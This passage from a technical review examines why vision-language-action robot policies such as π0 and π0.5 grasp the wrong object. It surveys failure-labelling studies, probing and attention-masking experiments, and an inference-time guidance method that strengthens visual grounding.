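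| Images and readings, with random height errors in training | 30 | 24 | 11 |
| Images only, ordinary wrist camera | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Images only, two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

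## Telling a wrong target from a perception or control error

When experimenters lowered π0's table by 8 cm, the robot failed all 30 attempts to put the pen in the holder. The count does not show whether the gripper closed above the pen, reached for something else or never got near either. Those details would help distinguish the possible explanations. A robot that has learned a wrong goal or a false cue, or that gives the scene more weight than the instruction, should still move skillfully but toward the wrong target, whereas one whose vision or control has failed should carry out the attempt badly.

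### Four outcomes

| Outcome | What happens | What it suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | The arm skilfully takes another object, or takes the right one to another place | A wrong goal, a false cue or a habit tied to the scene | The policy mistook one object for another |
| Right target, failed grasp | The gripper reaches the requested object but misses or drops it | A control error | A memorised movement that ends close to the object |
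| No purposeful motion | The arm stays still, drifts or stops halfway | The policy has no suitable action for the situation | Conflicting cues, or pauses in the training recordings |
| Target not detected | The policy does not pick out the requested object in the image | A perception error | Other objects hide the target |

*Labference* (2026) has a clear case of the second outcome. In its trials with a GPT model, the robot selected the correct laboratory weight all ten times but completed the task only eight times. In the other two trials, the weight slipped or fell.

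A video shows the first three outcomes. The fourth happens inside the policy and can cause any of the others. A robot that cannot pick out the mug may take the bowl, close its gripper beside the mug or stay still. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) describes a system in which a separate module isolates the requested object before the policy acts, so researchers could inspect that step. In most failures, the module had isolated the right object but the grasp failed. Less often, other objects hid most of the target, the module located it imperfectly, and the gripper collided with it. Most VLAs have no such step to inspect, so engineers must infer from the arm's behaviour whether the policy detected the target.

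### How researchers label failures

The mix of failures depends heavily on what the experimenters change. *VG-Steer* (2026) labelled each real-robot run with the first event that ended it. All 31 of the basic policy's failures were missed grasps when the objects' positions varied, but 11 of 16 were grasps of the wrong object when the task varied, so neither figure describes the policy in general. Similarly, wrong objects make up 30.2% of the 629 labelled failures in *FailPoint-X* (2026), but its developers filled fixed quotas, so this is not a failure rate.

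In *Spa-Bench*, Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias (2026) designed a test to separate errors in choosing an object from errors in handling it. They fine-tuned five VLAs on 1,200 demonstrations with a real SO101 arm and tested three of them fully. Training covered every object, movement and spatial concept in the test but left out certain pairings. For example, the robot practised "upside-down" with a striped cup, and it also moved an upside-down white cup that the instruction called only "a white cup". The test asked for the upside-down white cup with an upright one beside it.

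The experimenters reran 20 test scenes in each of six tasks with a direct instruction. For example, a request for the crushed soda can nearest to a toy plane became "Move the crushed Coke can into the bowl". The scene and the required movement stayed the same.

| Policy (120 scenes) | Spatial description | Direct instruction |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 60.8% | 89.2% |
| π0.5 | 45.0% | 83.3% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 41.7% | 81.7% |

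The arm could therefore perform most of the movements, and poor control explains only a small part of the failures. Tien-Smith and colleagues also gave each failed run one of nine labels, choosing the problem they judged most directly responsible. Four of the tasks each had a dominant kind of failure:

| Task | Example of a request | Main failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Leave exactly two objects in the bowl | No action | 148 of 150 |
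| Ordinal position | The third object from the left | Wrong object | 74 of 79 |
| Object state | The closed white cup | Right kind of object, wrong one | 75 of 77 |
| Relational placement (π0.5 and MolmoAct2 only) | The green pen to the left of the red block | Right object, wrong final position | 32 of 39 |

GR00T-N1.7 chose the correct cup in 17 of 50 trials and π0.5 in 18 of 50. If each scene offered two candidates, as in the white-cup example, random choice would give about 25 correct each, and a combined score of 35 or less out of 100 would occur only about 0.2% of the time. Poor perception alone would produce scores near 50%, so these policies seem to have preferred cups in the states they had been trained on for that kind of cup.

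A motionless arm is harder to interpret. In Counting, the policies stood still in 80 to 85% of trials when the bowl already held the right number of objects, but they also stood still when they had to act, so their stillness doesn't show that they understood the request. In the ordinal and object-state tasks, they moved in every trial even though no object fitted the request. Stillness can also be learned from the training recordings, which often begin with a pause. A version of GR00T-N1.7 trained on these pauses froze so often that the experimenters raised its arm slightly before each run.

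In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) studied clutter in simulation, using policies not fine-tuned on the benchmark. They labelled 611 runs in which π0.5, MolmoAct2 or DreamZero (a world action model) had to pick one object from among others.

| Label | Rule | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| No grasp attempt | The gripper touches no graspable object | 177 |
| Wrong object | The gripper touches or grasps another object | 157 |
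| Failed grasp | The gripper touches the right object but does not grasp it | 159 |
| Clutter collision | The arm goes for the right object but hits another | 26 |
| Success | The robot picks up the right object | 92 |

These rules do not quite match the four outcomes. A gripper that closes on air a centimetre from the target counts as "no grasp attempt", even though the arm was aimed correctly. A gripper that brushes a neighbouring object can count as "wrong object", unless the labeller judges that it was heading for the target.

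In scenes with more than one object near the target, contact with the wrong object accounted for almost the whole drop in success. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign of weak perception. The targets were reachable, since a planning program with full knowledge of the scene had already solved every task. But the clutter was designed to partly hide the targets, so the drop could reflect poor detection, a wrong goal or both.

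Labelling by hand is slow, but automatic labelling is not yet a good substitute. Guru and colleagues asked several vision-language models to classify the same runs, and the best averaged about 52% accuracy. Gemini 3.1 classified 74 of the 159 failed grasps as successes.

One run is also not enough to justify some failure labels. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) separates approaching the wrong object (10 failures of the standard policy) from ignoring the scene and following a training trajectory (15 failures). If the old target is still where the training trajectory ends, both labels fit the same run.

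Li, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *FIT-MAC*, automate the diagnosis while the robot works. Their program locates the requested object with a separate vision model, tracks the gripper and checks three conditions in order:

1. If the program is unsure of the located object, or the object no longer fits the scene or the instruction, it declares a target failure. It then locates the object again and gives the VLA an updated instruction.
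2. If the arm makes no progress while picking, it declares a pick failure.
3. If the arm makes no progress while placing, it declares a place failure.

After a pick or place failure, a simple controller takes over and steers the gripper to the located object or destination.

Li and colleagues illustrate the distinction with two runs. In the first, which they call a target failure, the instruction asks for the bowl that is not between the plate and the ramekin, and the arm grasps the one between them. In the second, which they call an execution failure, the arm grasps the right bowl but puts it in the ramekin instead of on the plate. However, the arm in the second run also handled the bowl competently and took it to the wrong place, so this too is wrong-target behaviour. A gripper that closed beside the right bowl would be a better example of failed execution.

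With both corrections, OpenVLA's average success on altered LIBERO tasks was 78.7%. It fell to 73.5% without the target correction and to 54.7% without the execution correction. The larger drop doesn't necessarily mean that execution errors are far more common, because the execution controller steers towards the located object and so also redirects an arm that was heading for the wrong one. When the task in a LIBERO-Object scene changed, OpenVLA never succeeded with the target correction alone, possibly because it neglected the updated instruction.

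### Finding the stage at which the choice goes wrong

*What Matters, When?* (Chavan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as conditional visual grounding, meaning that what a policy must find in the image depends on the stage of the task. It must find the object while picking and the receptacle while placing. In some tasks, the right receptacle also depends on the state of the scene. A robot can therefore choose correctly at one stage and wrongly at the next.

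They trained ACT, the policy behind Causal-ACT, on 100 demonstrations of each of two simulated pick-and-place tasks without any distractors. The object's position varied in both tasks and the receptacle's only in the second. They then added objects or receptacles that shared the target's colour, its shape or neither, and split success into three stages:

P(success) = P(pick) × P(lift | pick) × P(place | pick and lift)

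The second factor is the chance of lifting the object once the robot has picked it, and the third is the chance of then placing it correctly. In the second task, ACT succeeded in 99.7% of trials without distractors. With three extra objects of the target's colour, the factors were 39.2%, 93.8% and 95.5%, which multiply to about 35%, so nearly all of the loss occurred at the first stage. With two extra receptacles of the right shape, the robot still picked the object in 97.5% of trials, but placement fell to 33.9%.

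ACT therefore seems to have chosen objects mainly by colour and receptacles mainly by shape, at least with these items. The later factors include only runs that succeeded at the earlier stages, and those runs may have had easier scenes. Still, a general loss of skill would not depend so clearly on the distractor's colour at one stage and its shape at the other.

Chavan and colleagues chose three remedies to fit this diagnosis. They pasted extra objects and receptacles into the training images without changing the recorded actions, so that colour or shape alone no longer identified the target. They trained part of the network's attention to follow the stage of the task. They also gave the policy a cropped picture of the object while picking and of the receptacle while placing. The full training objective is

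L = L_ACT + λ₁ L_stage + λ₂ (1 − ⟨A, M_target⟩) + λ₃ ⟨A, M_distractor⟩

L_ACT is the ordinary ACT loss, and L_stage penalises errors in predicting the current stage. A is a map of where the chosen part of the network attends, each M marks the pixels of a target or distractor, and ⟨A, M⟩ measures how much the two overlap. The last two terms reward attention to the target and penalise attention to distractors. The λ values weight the terms.

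The table shows success when several kinds of distractor appeared at once.

| Policy | Task 1, simulated | Task 2, simulated | Task 1, real arm | Task 2, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ACT | 39.5% | 14.0% | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Pasted distractors only | 100.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| All three remedies | 94.5% | 88.5% | 13 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

Training on pasted distractors was enough when the receptacle stayed in place. When the receptacle moved, most of the remaining failures came from not finding it. The internal activity of the policy trained only on pasted distractors hardly changed when distractors appeared, but it carried less information about the receptacle's position. A robot that ignores distractors can still fail if it loses track of the right receptacle.

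Swapping the cropped pictures also tested target choice directly. In a separate task with cups, the robot chose the distractor in 0–1% of trials when given the picture of the target, and in 35–91% when given a picture of the distractor instead. The picture did not include the cup's location, so the policy still had to find the cup.

A smaller experiment used π0.5 to handle medical instruments whose correct destination depended on their visible state. The policy had trained with a coloured highlight. It succeeded in all 25 trials with the highlight and in 20 of 25 without it, and in all five failures it chose the wrong destination. This fits the same account, but an experiment with five trials per condition and subtask can show little more than that.

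### A test for the red-mug robot

Suppose the red-mug robot takes the red bowl when the engineer asks for the blue mug. To the earlier layout, with the blue mug in the middle, the red bowl on the right and the green cup on the left, she adds a grey can, a yellow sponge and a white box, which makes six objects. She leaves gaps wider than the arm's usual error, so that each grasp has one plausible target. She then proceeds as follows:

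1. *Check visibility and reach.* She confirms that nothing hides the blue mug from the cameras. She then puts it alone on the table, in each place that the later layouts use, and asks for it. If the arm cannot grasp it there, she has a control problem to fix first. Success shows only that the arm can reach, since a robot that grabs anything would also pass.
2. *Record the first gripper close.* She notes its position, the nearest object and any contact. The labelling rules in *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) similarly separate choosing the wrong named target from aiming at the right one and missing.
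3. *Swap positions.* The mug and the bowl change places.
4. *Change colour.* A grey bowl of the same shape replaces the red one, and a red can replaces the grey one.
5. *Remove the lure.* The red bowl leaves the table.
6. *Change the instruction.* She restores the first layout and asks for the grey can.

| What the policy does | First layout | Mug and bowl swapped | Bowl grey, can red | Bowl removed | Asked for the can |
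|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the instruction | Blue mug | Blue mug | Blue mug | Blue mug | Grey can |
| Takes the red thing | Red bowl | Red bowl | Red can | Unclear | Red bowl |
| Takes the thing on the left | Green cup | Green cup | Green cup | Green cup | Green cup |
| Repeats the usual movement | Old spot, empty | Old spot, empty | Old spot, empty | Old spot, empty | Old spot, empty |
| Goes to the bowl's first place | Red bowl | Blue mug | Grey bowl | Empty place | Red bowl |
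| Follows the instruction but mistakes the bowl for a mug | Red bowl | Red bowl | Grey bowl | Unclear | Grey can |

In the first layout, three different policies take the red bowl. Swapping the objects' positions identifies the policy that goes to a fixed place. Changing the colours and the instruction distinguishes the other two. A policy that pursues red things goes to the red can and ignores the new request, while one that misidentifies the bowl still takes it after the colour change but fetches the can when asked. Removing the distractor is the weakest test because, as in LIBERO-CF, a robot that grabs anything also does better with fewer objects on the table.

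The engineer should expect proportions and not a single matching row, since a network may blend the rules.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the arm takes the red bowl in 17 of 20 trials. If it chose among the six objects at random, the chance of at least 17 grasps of the bowl would be

P = Σ (k = 17 to 20) C(20, k) (1/6)ᵏ (5/6)²⁰⁻ᵏ = (142,500 + 4,750 + 100 + 1) / 6²⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹¹

The probability of this happening by chance is about 1 in 25 billion. If the engineer had not named the bowl in advance, she should count all five wrong objects, which raises the probability to about 1 in 5 billion. Much weaker results would still be informative. The probability of at least seven grasps of an object she had named in advance is 3.7%, and the probability of at least nine grasps of any one wrong object is about 1.4%. Chance results are much more likely with fewer objects. With only two on the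 table, the robot would grasp the wrong one at least 17 times out of 20 by chance in about one of every 780 sets of trials.

The calculation rules out random grabbing, which few people would have proposed as the explanation. An arm that always goes to the same place would also take the bowl every time if the bowl never moved. If the engineer shuffles the six objects among the six places before each trial, such an arm would take each object about one time in six, so the same calculation would rule it out too. Shuffling also makes the trials more independent. If a policy behaves almost identically whenever the scene is identical, 20 repeats of one scene provide little more than one observation.

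Even when chance can be ruled out as the explanation, the share of trials in which the robot takes the bowl remains uncertain. For 17 of 20 trials, Tien-Smith and colleagues' method gives a 95% interval of 64.0 to 94.8%, so the robot might take the bowl in only about two thirds of future trials.

### Cases that stay ambiguous

Li and colleagues' two bowls have the same colour and shape, and the robot must pick the one between the plate and the ramekin. If the arm takes the wrong bowl, it may have ignored the instruction, misunderstood "between", failed to see the ramekin or gone to a familiar place. Recolouring one bowl would give the robot a new way to identify it, so the engineer can instead leave the bowls in place and move the plate and ramekin to make the other bowl the correct one. A robot that always goes to the same bowl is not using the spatial relation. If it switches bowls at random,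 the engineer still cannot tell whether it misunderstood "between" or misperceived the scene.

A direct instruction is little help here. In Spa-Bench's cup task, the direct training instruction specified only the kind of cup, which fits both candidates. A test with that instruction can show that the arm can move such a cup, but not that it can choose between two.

Vision errors can also look like deliberate choices. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that mistakes disinfectant for hairspray. A steady grasp of the wrong bottle is wrong-target behaviour, although the cause is a perception error. The paper's system uses similar past cases to estimate how likely the vision model is to be right about each object, and the robot asks the user or clears an obstacle when the estimate is too uncertain. Asking would also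 settle which mug the user means by "the mug" when there are two on the table, which no test of the robot can do.

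## Whether the robot still sees the object it was asked for

Suppose the engineer's tests show that the mug robot reliably goes for the red bowl when she asks for the blue mug. She still does not know what became of the mug inside the policy. Three things could have happened:

- *Lost grounding.* The network no longer links the words "blue mug" to the right part of the image.
- *Unused grounding.* The network makes the link, but the link has no effect on the arm.
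- *Overridden grounding.* The link steers the arm towards the mug, but something else steers it more strongly towards the bowl.

If the robot has lost the link between the instruction and the object, the engineer has to teach it again. If the link is still there but unused or overridden, she may be able to get the robot to use it without new demonstrations. The arm's path can look the same in all three cases, so researchers have begun to examine the network's internal activity to tell them apart.

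### Probes, attention and masks

A VLA turns each word of the instruction and each small patch of the camera image into a vector called a token. It updates these tokens layer by layer and converts further tokens into the robot's actions.

A linear probe tests what information the vectors contain. Researchers run the policy with different instructions, record the vectors, and train a simple classifier to guess, for example, which object the instruction named. With x for a recorded vector, the probe gives each candidate object c a score and picks the highest:

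score(c) = x · w_c + b_c

Training the probe sets the weights w_c and offset b_c, while the policy stays frozen. If the probe also classifies new vectors correctly, those vectors contain the object's identity in an easily readable form.

A successful probe does not prove that the policy uses the information, because the probe learns its own weights and the policy may never combine its activations in the same way. Some probing tasks are also easy. When the instruction is "pick up the milk", the word "milk" is already in the input, so a probe on the instruction tokens can identify the object as long as later layers have not erased the word. It can do so even if those tokens carry no information about where the milk is.

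Tokens exchange information through attention, in which each token takes a weighted average over other tokens. Researchers can read these weights to check, for instance, whether the tokens for "wine bottle" put much weight on the patches that show the bottle, usually compared with the average patch. If the bottle covers four of an image's 256 patches, evenly spread attention would put 1.6% of the image's total weight on the bottle, and six times the average would put 9.4% there. A large weight on the bottle's patches is better evidence of grounding than a probe for the name, because it is tied to a location in the image, but it does not guarantee that the information affects the arm.

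Masking directly tests whether a connection between two groups of tokens affects what the robot does. Researchers block one group from attending to the other, leave the image and instruction unchanged, and observe how the arm moves. Because the network never trained without that connection, removing it may break the policy, so researchers have to check that the masked policy still moves competently.

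### The requested name survives inside the network

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, kept scenes unchanged but replaced the target's name in the instruction with that of another visible, reachable object. The LIBERO-Object training data included all of these objects. The researchers tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, then repeated the test with the VLAs in six real scenes. In the table, "went for" means a committed approach or an attempt to handle the object.

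| Model and setting | Went for original target | Went for requested object | Completed original task | Completed requested task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-Object | 86.5% | 13.0% | 69.5% | 11.5% |
| π0.5, real robot | 80.8% | 10.8% | 74.2% | 5.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, LIBERO-Object | 96.5% | 1.3% | 90.9% | 0.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 94.2% | 4.2% | 90.8% | 3.3% |
| LingBot-VA, LIBERO-Object | 96.3% | 1.8% | 84.4% | 1.3% |
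| FastWAM, LIBERO-Object | 98.3% | 0.5% | 95.0% | 0.0% |

They then trained probes on the two VLAs. They used 60 cases from ten LIBERO-Object scenes with six possible targets each, and 36 cases from six real scenes with six targets each. For each case, they averaged the vectors of the instruction's words. The probes identified the requested object almost perfectly, both before and after fine-tuning.

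This shows that fine-tuning did not erase the name, but it shows little more, because the instructions differed only in the object's name. Jiang and colleagues caution that a successful probe does not establish that the policy uses the information or links the name to the right object in the image. The probes could also identify the scene from the same vectors. All six real scenes came with the same six instructions, so in that test the information about the scene must have come from the images.

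The words did affect the arm, since π0.5's success fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on LIBERO-Object and from 98.0% to 11.7% on LIBERO-Goal when a random sentence replaced the instruction. As with the translated instructions, unfamiliar text may have disturbed the movement without conveying a task.

Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of input contributes to the actions by combining the attention weights with the size of the vectors they multiply. For π0.5, the instruction's share was about 26 to 28% on LIBERO, 9.7% on the real robot and 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. They interpret these shares as a weak contribution, but the share seems to be a poor guide to how much the instruction affects behavior. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success by about a third on both LIBERO-Object and RoboTwin's standard scenes (from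 72.8% to 48.9% on RoboTwin), although the instruction's share was about 15 times larger on LIBERO.

Their most distinctive finding concerns what fine-tuning did to the vectors of the instruction's words. They split the variation among these vectors into 12 components and calculated how much of each component only the scene or only the target could explain:

U_scene = R²(scene and target) − R²(target)

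U_target = R²(scene and target) − R²(scene)

R² is the share of the variation that the labels in brackets explain. Jiang and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning, U_scene was higher and U_target lower for all 12 components, at every layer they analysed from the second onwards. The name was still there, but the vectors now varied mainly with the scene. This fits the view that the scene outweighs the instruction, though they do not claim that the change caused the wrong choices.

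### Knowing the prompt and acting on it

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found a similar gap in five VLAs: π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5. Their prompts included the correct instruction, an empty one, a negated one and one that named the wrong object. In every model, a probe on the late layers identified the kind of prompt with over 99% accuracy, but the arm often behaved much the same whatever the prompt. When they told π0.5 not to do a task, it completed the task in 96.7% of 30 trials, compared with 86.7% under the normal instruction.

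Grant and colleagues conclude that the models encode the prompt but use it only when the scene leaves the task unclear. Most of their results fit this. With an empty instruction, for example, OpenVLA-OFT did well on LIBERO-Object and badly on LIBERO-Goal, and Fang and colleagues found the same pattern. But SmolVLA failed all 500 LIBERO-Object trials without an instruction.

Changing the model's internal activity gave stronger evidence. Given an empty instruction, π0.5 succeeded in 6% of LIBERO-Goal trials. Researchers then copied in activity recorded from its vision-language backbone under the correct instruction, and success rose to 80%, close to the normal 90%. Information in the backbone therefore does reach the arm. But the objects were in their usual places, so the copied activity could have conveyed either where the object was or where it usually is.

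Another experiment recorded activity in the action expert during one task and copied it into a different task. π0.5 then followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 trials. The effect was much weaker in SmolVLA (52.1%) and GR00T N1.5 (57.0%). In a test with a real UR10e arm, the experimenters moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 cm. With the copied activity, the arm still closed its gripper at the old coordinates in all 50 trials.

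Grant and colleagues take this as evidence that the action expert stores a movement tied to fixed coordinates and has no concept of the task. The evidence is weaker than it looks from the figures, because the team overwrote what appear to be the last two of the expert's 18 layers. The current image can change very little after that point, so a replay is expected. Without the copied activity, the same real robot went to the displaced object, so in that case at least, the policy did see the object and act on what it saw.

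### Going to the wrong place for two different reasons

Finding out whether grounding is lost, unused or overridden requires scenes in which the robot's learned habits would lead it away from the requested object. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* tests six VLAs in such scenes. It records where the gripper first closes and counts a reach if it closes on the requested object.

In the position test from LIBERO-PRO, the requested object swaps places with another and the instruction stays the same. Five of the models tested closed the gripper at the object's old place in 796 of 800 trials and never on the object. π0.5 went to the old place in 121 of 200 trials and reached the moved object in 42.

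This test cannot distinguish a habit tied to the scene from one tied to the words, because the scene's usual task also takes the arm to the object's old place. The researchers therefore kept the scene the same and requested a different object, using five scene-request pairs in which three locations differ: that of the original target, that of the requested object in its own training scenes, and that of the requested object now. An arm with a scene shortcut goes to the original target, one with an instruction shortcut goes to the requested object's old location, and one that connects the words to what it sees goes to the object itself.

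| Model | Trials | Original target's place | Requested object's old place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

The π models responded to the new instruction but went to a memorized location, where they took an object that was neither the original target nor the requested one.

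This is hard to reconcile with the results of Jiang and colleagues, who found that π0.5 approached the original target in 86.5% of LIBERO-Object trials. The layout may explain part of the difference. LIBERO-Object placed its targets in only two locations during training, so, as in LIBERO-CF, some approaches caused by the instruction may count as approaches to the original target. But in Jiang and colleagues' trials, π0.5 approached either the original target or the requested object 99.5% of the time, so it almost never approached a third object. The studies may have used different versions of the model or counted approaches differently. It remains uncertain which shortcut dominates in π0.5 across LIBERO-Object as a whole.

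### Whether the name still points to the object

The researchers next moved each of nine objects and measured attention from the words of the object's name to the image patches that showed it. As a control, they measured attention to the same patches when the instruction named a different object in the scene.

| Model | Attention when the instruction names the object | Attention when it names another object |
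|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 6.38 | 1.30 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1.50 | 1.43 |
| SmolVLA | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| π0-FAST | 1.23 | 0.63 |
| π0 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

π0.5 was the only model in which naming the moved object clearly drew attention to it. When the experimenters moved a wine bottle, for example, the share of attention on the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30%. In OpenVLA-OFT and SmolVLA, the moved object received slightly more attention than the image average, almost regardless of which object the instruction named. In π0-FAST, naming the object increased attention to it slightly.

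The π models share a vision-language backbone, PaliGemma, which links the name to the moved object before any robot training. The general-purpose versions of π0 and π0-FAST had lost this link before they were fine-tuned on LIBERO, so LIBERO's narrow data did not cause the loss. The general-purpose π0.5 had kept the link, but the comparison does not show which part of its training preserved it.

An example from Jiang and colleagues seems to contradict this. When they changed the instruction from "tomato sauce" to "BBQ sauce", π0.5's attention stayed on the tomato sauce, and the arm took it. But *Seeing Is Not Reaching* also reports that π0.5 grounds BBQ sauce weakly. In all ten images checked, some other object's name put more attention on the BBQ sauce than its own name did. For alphabet soup, butter, chocolate pudding and orange juice, the object's own name always put the most attention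 on it. The same model can therefore have intact grounding for one object and none for another.

### Two routes from the words to the arm

In π0.5, the instruction can influence the actions in two ways. The action tokens draw on the words themselves (the direct route) and on image tokens that have taken in information from the words (the image route).

An earlier study, VLA-Trace, also masked such connections. According to *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, blocking the direct route made little difference on the original LIBERO tasks, while disrupting the exchange between words and images could hurt performance much more. But every object in those tasks is in its usual place, so the result does not show what either route does when the object has moved.

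The researchers therefore masked each route in the position test. Masking the image route should reduce the number of reaches if the policy uses its grounding, and leave it unchanged if not. Masking the direct route should increase the number of reaches if that route interferes with grounding. The table shows the results for π0.5 over 200 trials.

| Route masked | First close on the moved object | First close at its old place | Task completed |
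|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Image route | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct route | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

In two of the five scenes, the swap put the object on LIBERO-Object's other target place, where an arm might go out of habit, so the researchers did not count reaches there. With the direct route masked, the gripper closed on the requested object 40 more times in those scenes, which is why completed tasks outnumber the reaches in the table.

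These results fit overridden grounding. The image route accounts for all the reaches that π0.5 makes, and the direct route pulls the arm back to the old place. Masking did not simply break the policy, since in the original scenes π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials without the direct route and, in a repeat of the experiment, in 213 of 250 without the image route.

Those familiar scenes also explain how both routes could survive training. While the object stays in its usual place, finding it in the image and remembering its place lead to the same movement, so the imitation loss does not favour either. The 50 demonstrations with the red mug had the same kind of ambiguity.

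In a further experiment, the researchers moved the orange juice and had π0.5's action tokens use the instruction for another object, while the image tokens still used the correct one. In 16 of 50 trials, the gripper closed where the other object had been during training. It never did so when the action tokens used the correct instruction or none. The direct route from the instruction to the action tokens evidently carries a remembered location associated with that instruction.

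With the direct route blocked, the arm still went to the old place in 61 trials, so something else also leads it there. Masking only the object's name on the direct route had almost no effect (30 reaches, compared with 29 with no mask), so the other words must also influence where the arm goes.

π0 behaved differently. It never reached the moved object in these 200 trials, with or without either mask. The researchers also changed only the object's name and measured which image tokens responded. In π0.5, the tokens showing the two named objects changed 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the rest of the image. In π0, they changed only about half as much as the rest.

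### Pathway-Separated Guidance

If one route helps and the other hurts, an engineer could strengthen the first and weaken the second. Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG) does this while the robot runs, without further training. π0.5 refines noise into an action chunk in small steps, each in a predicted direction v. At every step, PSG predicts the direction again with a route masked and treats the difference as that route's effect:

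v_g = v − v(image tokens cannot draw on object names)

v_d = v − v(action tokens cannot draw on the instruction)

v_new = v + a·v_g − b·v_d

v_g is the effect of grounding, and v_d is the effect of the direct route. The researchers set a = 5 and b = 1 and leave the gripper command unchanged.

In a one-dimensional example, let positive numbers point to the moved object and negative numbers to its old place. Suppose the four relevant predictions are:

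| Prediction | Direction |
|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | −0.4 |
| Image tokens cannot draw on the object's name | −0.5 |
| Action tokens cannot draw on the instruction | +0.1 |
| No instruction at all | 0 |

Then v_g = −0.4 − (−0.5) = 0.1, and v_d = −0.4 − 0.1 = −0.5. The new direction is −0.4 + 5 × 0.1 + 0.5 = +0.6, so the arm turns towards the object. Counterfactual Action Guidance, which strengthens the whole instruction, would give 0 + 1.5 × (−0.4 − 0) = −0.6 and push the arm harder towards the old place. Something similar happened with the alphabet soup. Counterfactual Action Guidance cut π0.5's reaches from 21 to 5 of 50, and most of the other grasps landed on the butter, which now stood in the soup's old place.

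On LIBERO-Object with moved targets, PSG raised the share of trials in which π0.5 reached the target from 22.0% to 52.6%, and the success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the ordinary LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7% to 95.2%. The researchers chose a and b partly on the same tasks, but on the 280 trials that shared no task or starting state with that selection, the reach rate still rose from 18.2% to 42.5%. Each prediction takes about 50% longer with PSG.

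The averages hide a sharp split between objects:

| Object | Reached by π0.5 | Reached with PSG |
|---|---|---|
| Cream cheese | 100% | 100% |
| Orange juice | 28% | 100% |
| Butter | 50% | 100% |
| Milk | 0% | 92% |
| Alphabet soup | 42% | 84% |
| Chocolate pudding | 0% | 48% |
| Tomato sauce | 0% | 2% |
| Salad dressing, BBQ sauce, ketchup | 0% | 0% |

The milk is the most striking case, because nothing in the ordinary policy's behavior suggested that π0.5 could find it. PSG can only amplify a signal that the policy already has, and the results for BBQ sauce and for π0 show this limit. With PSG, π0 reached the moved object in 6 of 500 trials, compared with none before, and completed no task.

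With PSG, π0.5 always reached the orange juice but completed that task in only 14% of trials. PSG also helped less when the experimenters changed the request instead of the object's position, raising success from 29.6% to 34.3%.

The target's distance from its usual place also matters. In LIBERO-Goal scenes where that distance was more than 30 cm, PSG raised the rate of reaching the target from 24% to 50%. When the researchers replaced the policy's own grounding signal with a push in the target's true direction, the rate was 81%. For most objects they checked, the policy's signal pointed the right way but was too weak to redirect the arm that far.

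### Lost in π0, overridden in π0.5

There is strong evidence that π0.5's grounding is overridden, at least for objects such as the soup, the butter and the milk. The evidence comes from interventions that changed where the arm went, and the effect of PSG is consistent with it. For BBQ sauce, the model's grounding seems weak or missing.

π0 is the clearest case of lost grounding. Its attention does not follow the object, its image tokens barely register the name, and masking the direct route uncovers no hidden ability. The loss concerns the link between word and object, which is not the same as blindness. When the experimenters moved targets in LIBERO-Goal by less than 20 cm, π0 still reached them in 42.5% of trials and π0-FAST in 80%, but beyond 30 cm the figures were 0% and 3%. The researchers suggest that the policies use the images for small corrections near the gripper without using them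 to choose the destination. This would also explain how a policy can track an object that it chose for the wrong reason.

The only evidence that π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and SmolVLA lose grounding comes from attention measurements. Information about the object could travel through tokens that the researchers did not measure, so lost grounding is plausible but has not yet been tested with masking. The researchers did not measure TurboVLA's attention.

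It is unclear whether GR00T N1.7 and the world action models still connect the requested name to the object in the image. Jiang and colleagues' probes show only that GR00T N1.7 retains the name, and they did not probe the world action models. They describe their results as a gap between what a policy encodes and what controls its actions, which suggests that the policy can still identify the object but doesn't use that information. But a policy could also keep the name and lose its link to the image. Masking the two routes would help to separate these cases, but so far this has been done only on two related models in simulation, and not on the real arms that went for the original target.

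## Whether better data or training removes the failure

π0 and π0.5 start from the same vision-language backbone, but only π0.5 still links some objects' names to the objects after they have moved. Physical Intelligence trained the two models differently, so training can evidently preserve this link or destroy it. Researchers disagree about whether training can also keep a robot from going for the wrong target.

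Optimists expect the failure to fade as data, backbones and training improve. Broader data would show several tasks in each scene, so the policy would need the instruction to tell which one to do. Stronger backbones would start out better at matching words to objects, and a better training order would keep robot data from damaging that ability. OpenVLA's comparison supports the point about backbones, since changing only the backbone changed success by 35 points in scenes with several objects.

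Skeptics reply that users will still fine-tune their models. If someone buys a robot arm and records a few dozen demonstrations of one task on one table, the policy can again learn to infer the task from the table. Kim and colleagues saw this in a model that had already trained on varied viewpoints, backgrounds and lighting.

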